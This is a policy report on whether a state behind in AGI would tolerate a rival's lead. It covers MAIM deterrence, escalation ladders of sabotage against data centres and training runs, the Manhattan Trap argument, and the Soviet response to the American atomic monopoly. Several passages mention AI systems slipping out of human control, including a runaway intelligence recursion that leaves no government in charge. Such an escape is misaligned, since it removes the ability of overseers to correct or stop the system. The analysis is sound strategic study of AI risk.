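# Would a rival state accept another's lead in AGI? Deterrence, sabotage and the comparison with the atomic arms race

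## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A single system could design a computer chip, draft a contract and plan an army's supply routes, jobs that normally take people with different training. Companies in the United States and China are working towards AGI, and many strategists expect large economic and military gains for whichever state gets there first. This raises the old question of what a great power does when its main rival is about to become much stronger.

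In this report, the leader is the state ahead in AI capability and the laggard is the rival behind it. American firms lead now, so most writers treat China as the laggard, but the roles could switch. A laggard that believes its rival is months from AGI has roughly five options. It can accept the lead. It can race, putting more money, chips and electricity into its own programme and probably spending less time on safety. It can bargain, perhaps offering restraint elsewhere in return for access to the technology or a say in its use. It can steal the leader's work. Or it can sabotage the leader's project, by anything from quietly corrupting software to firing missiles at a data centre.

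Some of these options conflict with each other. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, spying on them, and then putting the technology to better use than they do. A government with that plan needs the leader's laboratories to keep working, whereas sabotage suits a state that is also racing and wants more time.

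Theft and sabotage can tempt the United States as well as China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises the government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

### The claim, and its two halves

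Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject the assumption that rivals would "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance" in AI, and expect sabotage instead. The question here is whether they are right. The answer depends a good deal on how long the lagging state expects the imbalance to last, since a state that expects to catch up soon has much less reason to do anything drastic.

Their main worry is superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system might invent a weapon that no engineer had imagined, whereas AGI might do the work of a good weapons engineer. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" "more of a placeholder than a definition". The complaint is fair, and it matters in practice because how frightening a lead looks to a government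 depends on what it takes the phrase to mean.

The most frightening kind of lead is a decisive advantage, which some authors call a "strategic monopoly". It would let one state impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. For example, a state would have this advantage if it could find and disable every missile and submarine its rival owned, and then dictate terms over Taiwan. Faster economic growth alone would not be enough, at least for a long while. CNAS stresses that reaching AGI need not bring a decisive advantage. A state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, which might not always work.

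The claim that a rival would not accept another state's lead in AGI conflates what a laggard would want to do with what it could do. Mueller describes two conditions for wanting to use force. A government needs a motive, such as fear for its state's survival, and it must then decide that force is a good response, given the risks. Many governments have had the motive without deciding to use force. To act, a laggard must also know that the leader is close to AGI, and be able to reach the project and do it lasting damage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's progress. It may miss the advance that matters, or it may mistake ordinary activity for a threat and attack for no reason.

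The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument differently, into three steps: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, so China acts to prevent that, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Only the first two steps concern the laggard, China. Even if China were willing and able to interfere, an American president could still press on.

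Separating a state's ability to attack from its willingness to do so matters most when reading history. From outside, a state that could have attacked a rival but chose not to looks the same as one that had no means of attacking, but only the first has shown any tolerance of the rival's lead.

### Fighting sooner, and striking first

Sabotage of an AGI project would normally be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack is made because the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. In *Striking First*, Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006) explain that the preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while the preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Their example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967, launched to avert a coordinated assault by its neighbours. They consider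 it arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Israel wanted to stop it from getting them.

Writers on AI confuse "preventive" with "preemptive". Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "preventive sabotage", but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the idea as a threat to "preemptively sabotage" a rival's project. A preemptive attacker believes that war is coming whatever it does, while a preventive attacker acts on a forecast of a later threat, and much can change before then. The traditional rule for anticipatory self-defence requires the enemy's attack to be imminent, which makes preventive attacks illegal. However, *Striking First* notes that some legal scholars would allow an attack when the attacker is about to lose its last chance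 to forestall the threat, as in the Osirak case. A state that is behind might well use that argument in the final months of a rival's AGI project.

A rival state might also stop feeling the difference between prevention and preemption. Suppose its leaders believed that a finished AGI would disable their nuclear forces within days. Sabotage would still be preventive by the definition, since nobody had ordered a strike on them, but it would feel like preemption to them. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how near or how powerful it really is.

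The best-known explanation for why a state might attack a rival that has threatened nobody is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight now. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that this can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly and neither is bent on conquest. Because both sides lose something by fighting, there is always some division of the disputed goods that both would prefer to war. But once the rising state has grown, it can demand a better division, and there is no world government to hold it to the old one. If the expected shift in power is large compared with the losses from war, the declining state does better by attacking now. In Fearon's account, it fears a future attack less than the peace terms it would later have to accept.

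Fearon's main illustration is 1914. German and Austrian leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but everyone could see that the promise would be unenforceable. Fearon doubts that this preventive logic caused the war by itself, but says it made Berlin much more willing to risk one. He also says that a rising state can remove the reason for attacking it by handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. In the case of AI, a leading state's promise never to use AGI to pressure China over trade or Taiwan would do little on its own to reassure China, but sharing part of the technology might do more.

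### Punishment, denial and sabotage

Deterrence means persuading someone beforehand not to do something. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. For example, the leading state might warn that it will answer any attack on its data centres with an attack on its rival's power grid. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for instance by hardening the data centres and keeping copies of the AI model in several places. Both terms come from the strategist Glenn Snyder, who used denial to describe forces that could block an enemy from gaining territory (Royal Australian Navy, 2025).

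Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment each have a weakness when applied to AI. Denial still depends on attackers having something to lose by trying, as Mueller notes, because an adversary that loses almost nothing may as well keep trying. Punishment depends on knowing whom to punish. The United States would know who had bombed its data centres, but it might never trace a subtle cyberattack to its source. Attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, however.

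The laggard can practise deterrence too. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the prospect of sabotage deters any bid for AI dominance. An American government might, for example, give up a secret crash programme because it expected Chinese agents to wreck it. The threatened actions form an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps from spying to open war. A laggard might begin by infiltrating a laboratory, then covertly damage its computers, and bomb a data centre only if those steps failed.

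The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first. MAD is the purest form of deterrence by punishment, but MAIM works mainly by denial, meaning the leader is supposed to hold back because its project would fail. Punishment matters only at the top of the escalation ladder, where the threat is a wider war.

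### Two nuclear analogies

The phrase "the nuclear analogy" is misleading because it covers two very different situations, only one of which was MAD. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had an atomic monopoly, and its bombers could in principle have destroyed Soviet cities without Moscow being able to answer in kind. From about the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other even if the other struck first.

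The later situation was stable because of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the usual example. A state with this capability can be far weaker in every other respect and still be very dangerous to invade. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not made it any easier to invade North Korea and depose its government, or even to talk it out of building more weapons.

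An AGI lead looks more like the atomic arms race in 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, than in 1965, when both superpowers had it. The laggard has to guess what the leader will do with AGI and how long the monopoly will last. Yet most proposals for managing the danger borrow from the later period. The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD). *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the superpower rivalry, and proposes making AI industries resilient enough to survive an attack. Borrowing from that period may still be sensible, but it needs an argument, because sabotage threats may not last as a deterrent the way a submarine fleet does. A threat to sabotage an AGI project may lose its force on the day the project succeeds, if the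 leader can then protect itself, so the laggard has a deadline that neither superpower had under MAD.

The period of American nuclear monopoly is also an imperfect comparison. Stalin's Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, while the United States and China both have them now. A state that gained an AGI monopoly would therefore begin with its rival still able to hit it with nuclear weapons. If AGI could not remove that threat, the laggard would keep its nuclear deterrent, and waiting would be less dangerous. If AGI could remove it, or the laggard's leaders believed it could, they might see waiting as surrender.

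### What the evidence can settle

No state has yet faced this choice, so all the evidence is indirect. Strategic argument can establish what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether leaders in Beijing or Washington share them. The American atomic monopoly is a single case. It is enough to refute the claim that no great power ever lives with a rival's monopoly, but it is little evidence of how often one would, and even less if the Soviet Union had no way to stop the Americans. Attacks on nuclear programmes, including some that governments planned and then called off, provide more cases, but few of the targets could have retaliated as the United States or China could.

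Technical studies can rule out some things, such as a defence that breaks the laws of physics, and can put rough limits on what a spy agency could see or a saboteur could break. A frightened government may still believe otherwise. Formal models make assumptions explicit. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that have the same information and each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The model is useful for studying why countries race, but it does not include the option of attacking.

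Exercises put participants in the role of decision-makers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants work through an AI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Such sessions are good at revealing options and worries that nobody had written down, but players don't have to live through a war they choose to start. Governments' actual behavior is better evidence because they face real consequences for their mistakes, but the most relevant operations are secret.

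Government statements deserve more suspicion, since a state gains by sounding more resolved than it is. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Germans had already decided to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and they were wrong. If Beijing or Washington declared that it would never accept the other's AGI monopoly, the declaration would be similarly hard to judge, because a state would have reason to make it even if it were bluffing.

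Finally, the history of arms control shows what terms rivals have accepted, which helps in judging whether a laggard might settle for less than parity. But nuclear weapons programmes have infrastructure that outsiders can observe. For AI, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian uses are so entangled that checking on one would expose secrets about the other, and a bargain that neither side can check is a weak solution to a commitment problem.

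## The strategic argument that a rival would sabotage a bid for dominance

### From fear to sabotage

The argument for expecting sabotage starts with a government that is behind in AI and learns that its rival is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this government has reason to fear for its survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. If the rival keeps control, it could use the system to invent weapons that nobody else can match. They compare the likely result to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. If the rival loses control, the system might kill or subjugate people everywhere, including the lagging state's citizens.

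Promises would do little to calm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, with a far larger shift in power than anyone foresaw in 1914. The leader's allies would also fear a loss of control, even though they have no reason to expect an invasion.

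Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all AI research and each generation designs the next, could turn a lead of a few months into one large enough to frighten a nuclear-armed state. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. At a decade per year, a three-month head start would be worth two and a half years of ordinary research.

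The gap between the two states matters more to the laggard than how capable either has become. One of MAIM's defenders, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, wrote that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage too, since it narrows the gap. If so, a laggard that can steal models has less need to damage its rival's AI projects.

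The last step in the argument is that the rival has the means to sabotage the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres too large and hot to bury easily, lax security at most laboratories, and a chip supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years. A rival that is both frightened and able to act will prefer sabotage to waiting. The leader can foresee this, so it either never bids for dominance or abandons the bid early.

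This argument concerns superintelligence, and its defenders do not apply it to every lead in AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that a threat to attack a rival for reaching "AGI" would be too vague to deter anyone. They would tie the threat to an intelligence recursion, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Even if they are right, a laggard might tolerate a rival's AGI while the rival used it to write software or design aircraft, and act only when the rival used it for AI research. That may happen soon after the rival reaches AGI, because AI research is one of the first jobs an AI company would give it.

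### The escalation ladder

The escalation ladder starts with espionage, which intelligence agencies would carry out anyway. The next steps are covert operations to spoil a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies. The top rung is hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In the IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney adds assassinations of researchers and the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks China would be much less likely to take the extreme steps than the mild ones.

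An escalation ladder has some advantages over a single large threat. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, explains that a ladder gives the leader a chance to back down after a small loss and lets the laggard find out whether small measures are enough. A state's threats are also more credible once it has already damaged one project. MIRI does not oppose coercion as such. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with airstrikes on rogue data centres as a last resort.

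The escalation ladder may be missing a step, however. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile at the United States that the Americans would know was conventional rather than nuclear. If cyberattacks failed, China's next step might look to American commanders like the start of a nuclear war. A Chinese leader who understood this might stop at cyberattacks, even if the ladder included further steps.

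### How close is the parallel with MAD?

Wildeford and Delaney tested the parallel by listing seven features that make MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time and traceable to its sender. The victim could still retaliate, and the retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that AI development has no clear equivalent of the unmistakable attack, may be hard to see, makes attribution difficult, and lacks this shared understanding. They mark the remaining features as uncertain.

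Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these features do not matter. Under MAIM the laggard acts before the leader finishes its project, so its threat does not depend on surviving a first strike. The sabotage also does not need to be traceable, because an anonymous attack ruins a training run just as effectively. They now call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

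The comparison with Iran resolves the problems of attribution and retaliation, but not the problem of shared understanding, because a leader cannot be deterred by a danger it has not noticed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. The comparison also gives up the most reassuring feature of MAD. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War was stable because neither side could strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM makes readiness to strike first a standing policy.

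Some also claim that this condition already exists, or nearly does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang originally described states as "already approaching" it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote more cautiously that they expect MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. The cautious version is easier to defend. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats the whole idea as an example of hype about military AI.

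Successful covert sabotage would leave little public trace, so a lack of reports is only limited evidence that it hasn't happened. But a deterrent has to be visible to the people it is meant to restrain, and the Americans who want a larger lead do not sound deterred.

### The case for getting ahead

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the strategic case earlier that year, arguing that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in the race, and that the survival of the free world was therefore at stake. On this view, restraint is reckless because it might give China the advantage. Dung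 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that by July 2025 the phrase "Winning the Race" was in the title of the US government's AI Action Plan.

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, makes a more moderate case in *2028* (2026). In May 2026 it estimated the American lead at several months or more. It argued that tighter controls on chip exports, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It wants this partly because it fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best AI, such as automating surveillance and repression that now require large numbers of people.

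Anthropic also argues that a large lead would be safer than a small one. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would ease both problems, and Anthropic thinks it would also give talks with China about AI safety their best chance. Under MAIM, by contrast, a large gap causes the trouble. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals would hold back, though its point about pressure on safety is sound.

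A lagging state's response to such a lead would depend on how it expected the contest to develop. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would face no final deadline and have less reason to take desperate measures. But Anthropic also expects an advantage in computing power to compound into better algorithms and then into a durable lead in AI itself. The more durable that lead, the less the prospect of a continuing contest would reassure Beijing.

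### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs used to justify an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence also give China and Russia a reason to attack it. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If they are right, a government will regard a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might prefer a limited war to waiting. Katzke and Futerman add that the option of a non-nuclear attack might make war more likely, because the attacker could hope to avoid full-scale retaliation.

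They consider three reasons a rival might not sabotage the bid and find a problem with each. Rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but in that case they are not racing, and the United States need not race either. The United States might hide how close it was, but a project of that size would leave signs in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might prefer racing to fighting because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning. But that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety, which would remove the safety margin that advocates of an American lead promise.

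Better security does not solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead shrinks. If they cannot, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up, and an attack looks more attractive. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single strike could do more damage.

The trap argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who openly relies on a decisive advantage, but a weaker one to someone who wants a technological lead without expecting it to disarm anyone. Katzke and Futerman accept this distinction and aim their argument only at the race to superintelligence. They may also set too strict a condition for the third escape. A laggard can keep the peace without expecting to win, as long as it expects second place to be bearable. China may well expect that if it trails by some months and can copy much of what it sees.

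Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does but would race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so too is more than one in nine. These numbers are invented, however, and different assumptions can easily reverse the answer. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build.

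Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by adjusting the payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Then they lower the value of both states racing, because haste raises risks such as preventive war and misuse and leaves less time to make AI safe. They also lower the value of racing alone, because theft, sabotage or loss of control might keep the winner from dominating anyone. In the revised table, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint.

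In the revised table, racing is still the better choice if the rival races and no worse than restraint if it does not, so a state unsure of its rival would still lean towards racing. The paper's argument therefore needs a further premise, that one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. The paper argues for this premise. It cites research that found no good evidence that China was pursuing an AGI race in 2025, and warns that an American sprint could start one.

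### How likely is each step?

Delaney divides the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks it about 70 percent likely that if the United States alone built superintelligence, China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would set back American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The probability that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent.

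Delaney's figures imply a 42 percent chance that China would both fear disempowerment and sabotage the American project effectively. That excludes failed attempts, so his estimate of China's willingness to try must be higher. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they make it harder to assume that a frightened great power would automatically attempt sabotage.

The first doubt is whether China would see the danger in time. Delaney thinks it would if an AI take-off lasted months to years, but a faster one might catch it unawares and a slower one might never give any country a large lead. He also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could find out too late to act.

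Mazarr doubts that a frightening moment would come, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many incremental steps, unevenly across fields, and with years between many discoveries and their practical effects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly suggest that an AI one generation ahead might not confer a decisive advantage, though one fifteen generations ahead might. They add that a runaway acceleration might leave no human government in control of the result, in which case no state would dominate the others.

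Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that the recursion could open a large gap quickly, even if progress had been smooth until then. They also expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the danger as American ones, and note that spies and cyber commands need little reason to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. This is a convincing argument that a rival would prepare an attack, but political leaders would have to order it, and they would be weighing their experts' forecast against the immediate risk of war.

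Delaney finds a strong logical case that China would be willing to act, but a weaker psychological one. He mentions that the United States could make a promise binding by building into the AI itself a refusal to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that it would accept such a tight constraint. However, a decisive advantage might still be risky to use. If a few Chinese missiles survived, for example, American cities would be at risk, so the United States might have the power to disempower China and still prefer to trade with it.

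China might also trust its ability to catch up, or find it unthinkable to bomb another country's civilian computers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right, but the norm would have to change in time to stop the leader. Delaney observes that a war over Taiwan would speed up that change, because further attacks on American soil would no longer seem so outlandish.

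Russia may be the more dangerous laggard. It has less hope than China of competing in AI, so waiting has less to offer it.

China's decision also depends on how the United States would respond, since there is little point in starting a confrontation if Washington will not back down. Washington might think China was bluffing, because many of Beijing's "final warnings" have come to nothing. American leaders would find it easier to yield if China also held back its own AI, or if they could present a slowdown as a response to their own worries about safety.

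### Where would the red line be?

MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The leader must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line. The laggard must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly, and must be both able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the leader's expected gain, and the leader must care about both. MIRI considers the line to be MAIM's biggest weakness.

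MIRI argues that an intelligence recursion is a poor place to draw the line for sabotage because it comes so late. A company might use AI programmers for ordinary software one week and for designing their own successors the next. If the recursion then moved fast, a rival would have almost no time to find out and respond. The leader could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's 2026 paper describes AI doing more and more of the work of improving AI, which is how such an approach would look from inside. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible is also difficult, because they tend to arrive as part of general improvements and even the developers cannot predict them well.

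Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that no rule states exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before NATO shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it were certain of going unpunished.

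These examples show that a state can be vague about when it will respond, but they are less helpful when the laggard cannot tell what has happened. A blackout or an aircraft over Estonia is a public event, whereas a recursion would take place inside a company's computers. An AI Frontiers article argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which could then support more precise red lines. MIRI calls this circular, since the laggard needs a line it can monitor before it can make the threat meant to secure inspections. The laggard could instead threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would be much more dangerous blackmail.

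MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor those more easily, but a line that early would delay many of AI's benefits. It would also require a lagging state worried about AGI to threaten force over factories and data centres that its rival was already building for ordinary commercial reasons.

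### Why a delay deters less than annihilation

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage would do little to deter a state from attempting an AI project, even if red lines were clearer. A state that gives up its project is about as badly off as one whose project is destroyed by saboteurs, since either way it has lost the project. The threat is weaker still if, as MIRI argues, sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model, repair the damage and carry on.

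A rough calculation shows how MAIM differs from MAD. Suppose that a leading state values a decisive advantage at 100 units and counts a wrecked project as a loss of 1 unit. Racing then benefits it on average if its chance of success is above about 1 percent. Now suppose that failure means the destruction of its cities, which it counts as a loss of 100 units. It then needs better than even odds for racing to be worthwhile. MAIM is premised on an enormous prize, and the larger the prize, the smaller the chance of success needed to justify racing.

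The leader can also try again after an act of sabotage. Saboteurs would have to succeed every time until the leader gave up or the two sides reached an agreement, while the leader would have to succeed only once. Under MAD, the attacker gets no second attempt, and the victim's retaliation works even after the attacker has achieved all its aims.

MIRI concedes that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a vast investment might deter some leaders. Sabotage can also help the laggard a great deal by delaying the leader. If China were six months behind and delayed the Americans by six months, it would erase their lead without stopping anyone's research. This is a reason to expect sabotage even if it deters nobody, provided that the Americans do not slow China down by as much in return. In the exercises MIRI has observed, both sides usually sabotage each other and continue at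 a slower pace.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might race on regardless, but say that MAIM would still be useful. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could steer the leader towards safer ones. The leader would also have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could consider their next steps. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would in practice go ahead under these conditions.

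This is a reasonable account of how sabotage could slow a race, but the deterrence comes mostly from the next steps. MIRI had predicted that if damage to the project is too weak a threat, the laggard has to threaten things outside it, which turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment and raises the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the same shift because, as AI projects become better protected against hackers and spies, missiles may be the only effective threat left. They also think that sabotage can only delay a project, because cheaper chips and better algorithms will eventually make the huge data centres unnecessary. They would still consider it if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent, since the delay could be used to make AI safer.

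### Threatening the saboteur

The leader can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney cite the US government's 2018 nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader thinking of crippling an American AI project would have to consider that, and might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that vague warnings work. If this threat does protect the power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging data centres, especially if they were essential to the economy and the armed forces by then.

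They also dispute who the aggressor would be. RAND complains that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. Many governments might agree if the bid were obvious, but an American president whose data centres had just burned down probably would not, and the president's reaction is the one Beijing would have to predict.

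Rehman and his colleagues also object that MAIM could fail to deter and still start a war. They doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify an attack. Yet two governments that both adopted the doctrine would grow more suspicious of each other, each knowing that the other might strike on a guess. The country in the lead would have a strong reason to hurry, because finishing first might remove the threat for good. Rehman and his colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

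Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. Clear warnings, gradual escalation and inspections are meant to reduce them. Mazarr would rather have the two governments make their societies harder to hurt and promise not to attack each other's AI. They disagree partly about whether governments make an existing threat less dangerous by announcing it. Announcing it would give the leader a chance to stop, but would also reveal what the leader needs to protect and how quickly it needs to move.

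## A single case: the Soviet Union and the American atomic monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, the kind of imbalance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to resist. Stalin did not accept it, but rather than go to war he built his own bomb as fast as he could and conceded very little in the meantime. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme and gained little from its monopoly by threats. How far this case is a guide to AGI depends on why the two governments behaved as they did.

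### Stalin's crash programme

Before Hiroshima the Soviet atomic project was small but well informed. The German invasion had halted nuclear research in 1941, and Stalin let it resume in September 1942 to find out whether a bomb was feasible. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Soviet intelligence gave the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, a clear picture of American progress. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb and spied for Moscow, reported that the Americans planned a test for 10 July 1945 and would use the bomb on Japan if it worked.

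Yet Stalin and his closest colleagues still did not understand what the weapon would mean for international politics, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), describing research by the historian David Holloway. At the Potsdam Conference that July, Truman told Stalin about the successful test, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books reports some doubt about whether Stalin understood him.

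Stalin responded to the bombing of Hiroshima two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, by setting up a special committee on the bomb under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief. The project was now a crash programme, Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Much of the country was in ruins, but Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. He did not insist on a sophisticated weapon. The Wilson Center's *Did Hiroshima Save Japan from Soviet Occupation* quotes him as saying that all great inventions were crude at first, like the steam locomotive. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki.

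Stalin seems to have feared American demands more than the damage American bombs could do. According to the Wilson Center account, he wanted the bomb mainly as the mark of a great power, and his ambassador in Tokyo played down the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But he saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deprive it of gains in the Far East and let Washington dictate the postwar settlement. He responded with a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". American diplomats hoped he would be more pliable at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, but the Soviet side took a hard line because Stalin thought any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

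Stalin also had the Red Army. While Kurchatov worked on the bomb, the Soviet Union strengthened its air defences and reorganised its ground and air forces for large offensives. Holloway calls the evidence on Soviet planning fragmentary, but in 1950 Moscow appears to have planned to respond to American bombing by trying to push the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. The threat to Western Europe amounted to deterrence by punishment.

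The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Moscow had expected to end the American monopoly around the beginning of 1948, the target it set in 1946, while the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most probable date. Both mistakes probably helped to keep the peace, since Moscow thought it would soon catch up and Washington thought it could put off hard decisions.

### What the monopoly amounted to

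For most of the period the American arsenal was tiny. Older estimates, such as those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, are well above the official figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet figures below are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

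| Year | US bombs, official count | Total US yield, megatons | US bombs, older estimate | Soviet bombs, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 | 0 |
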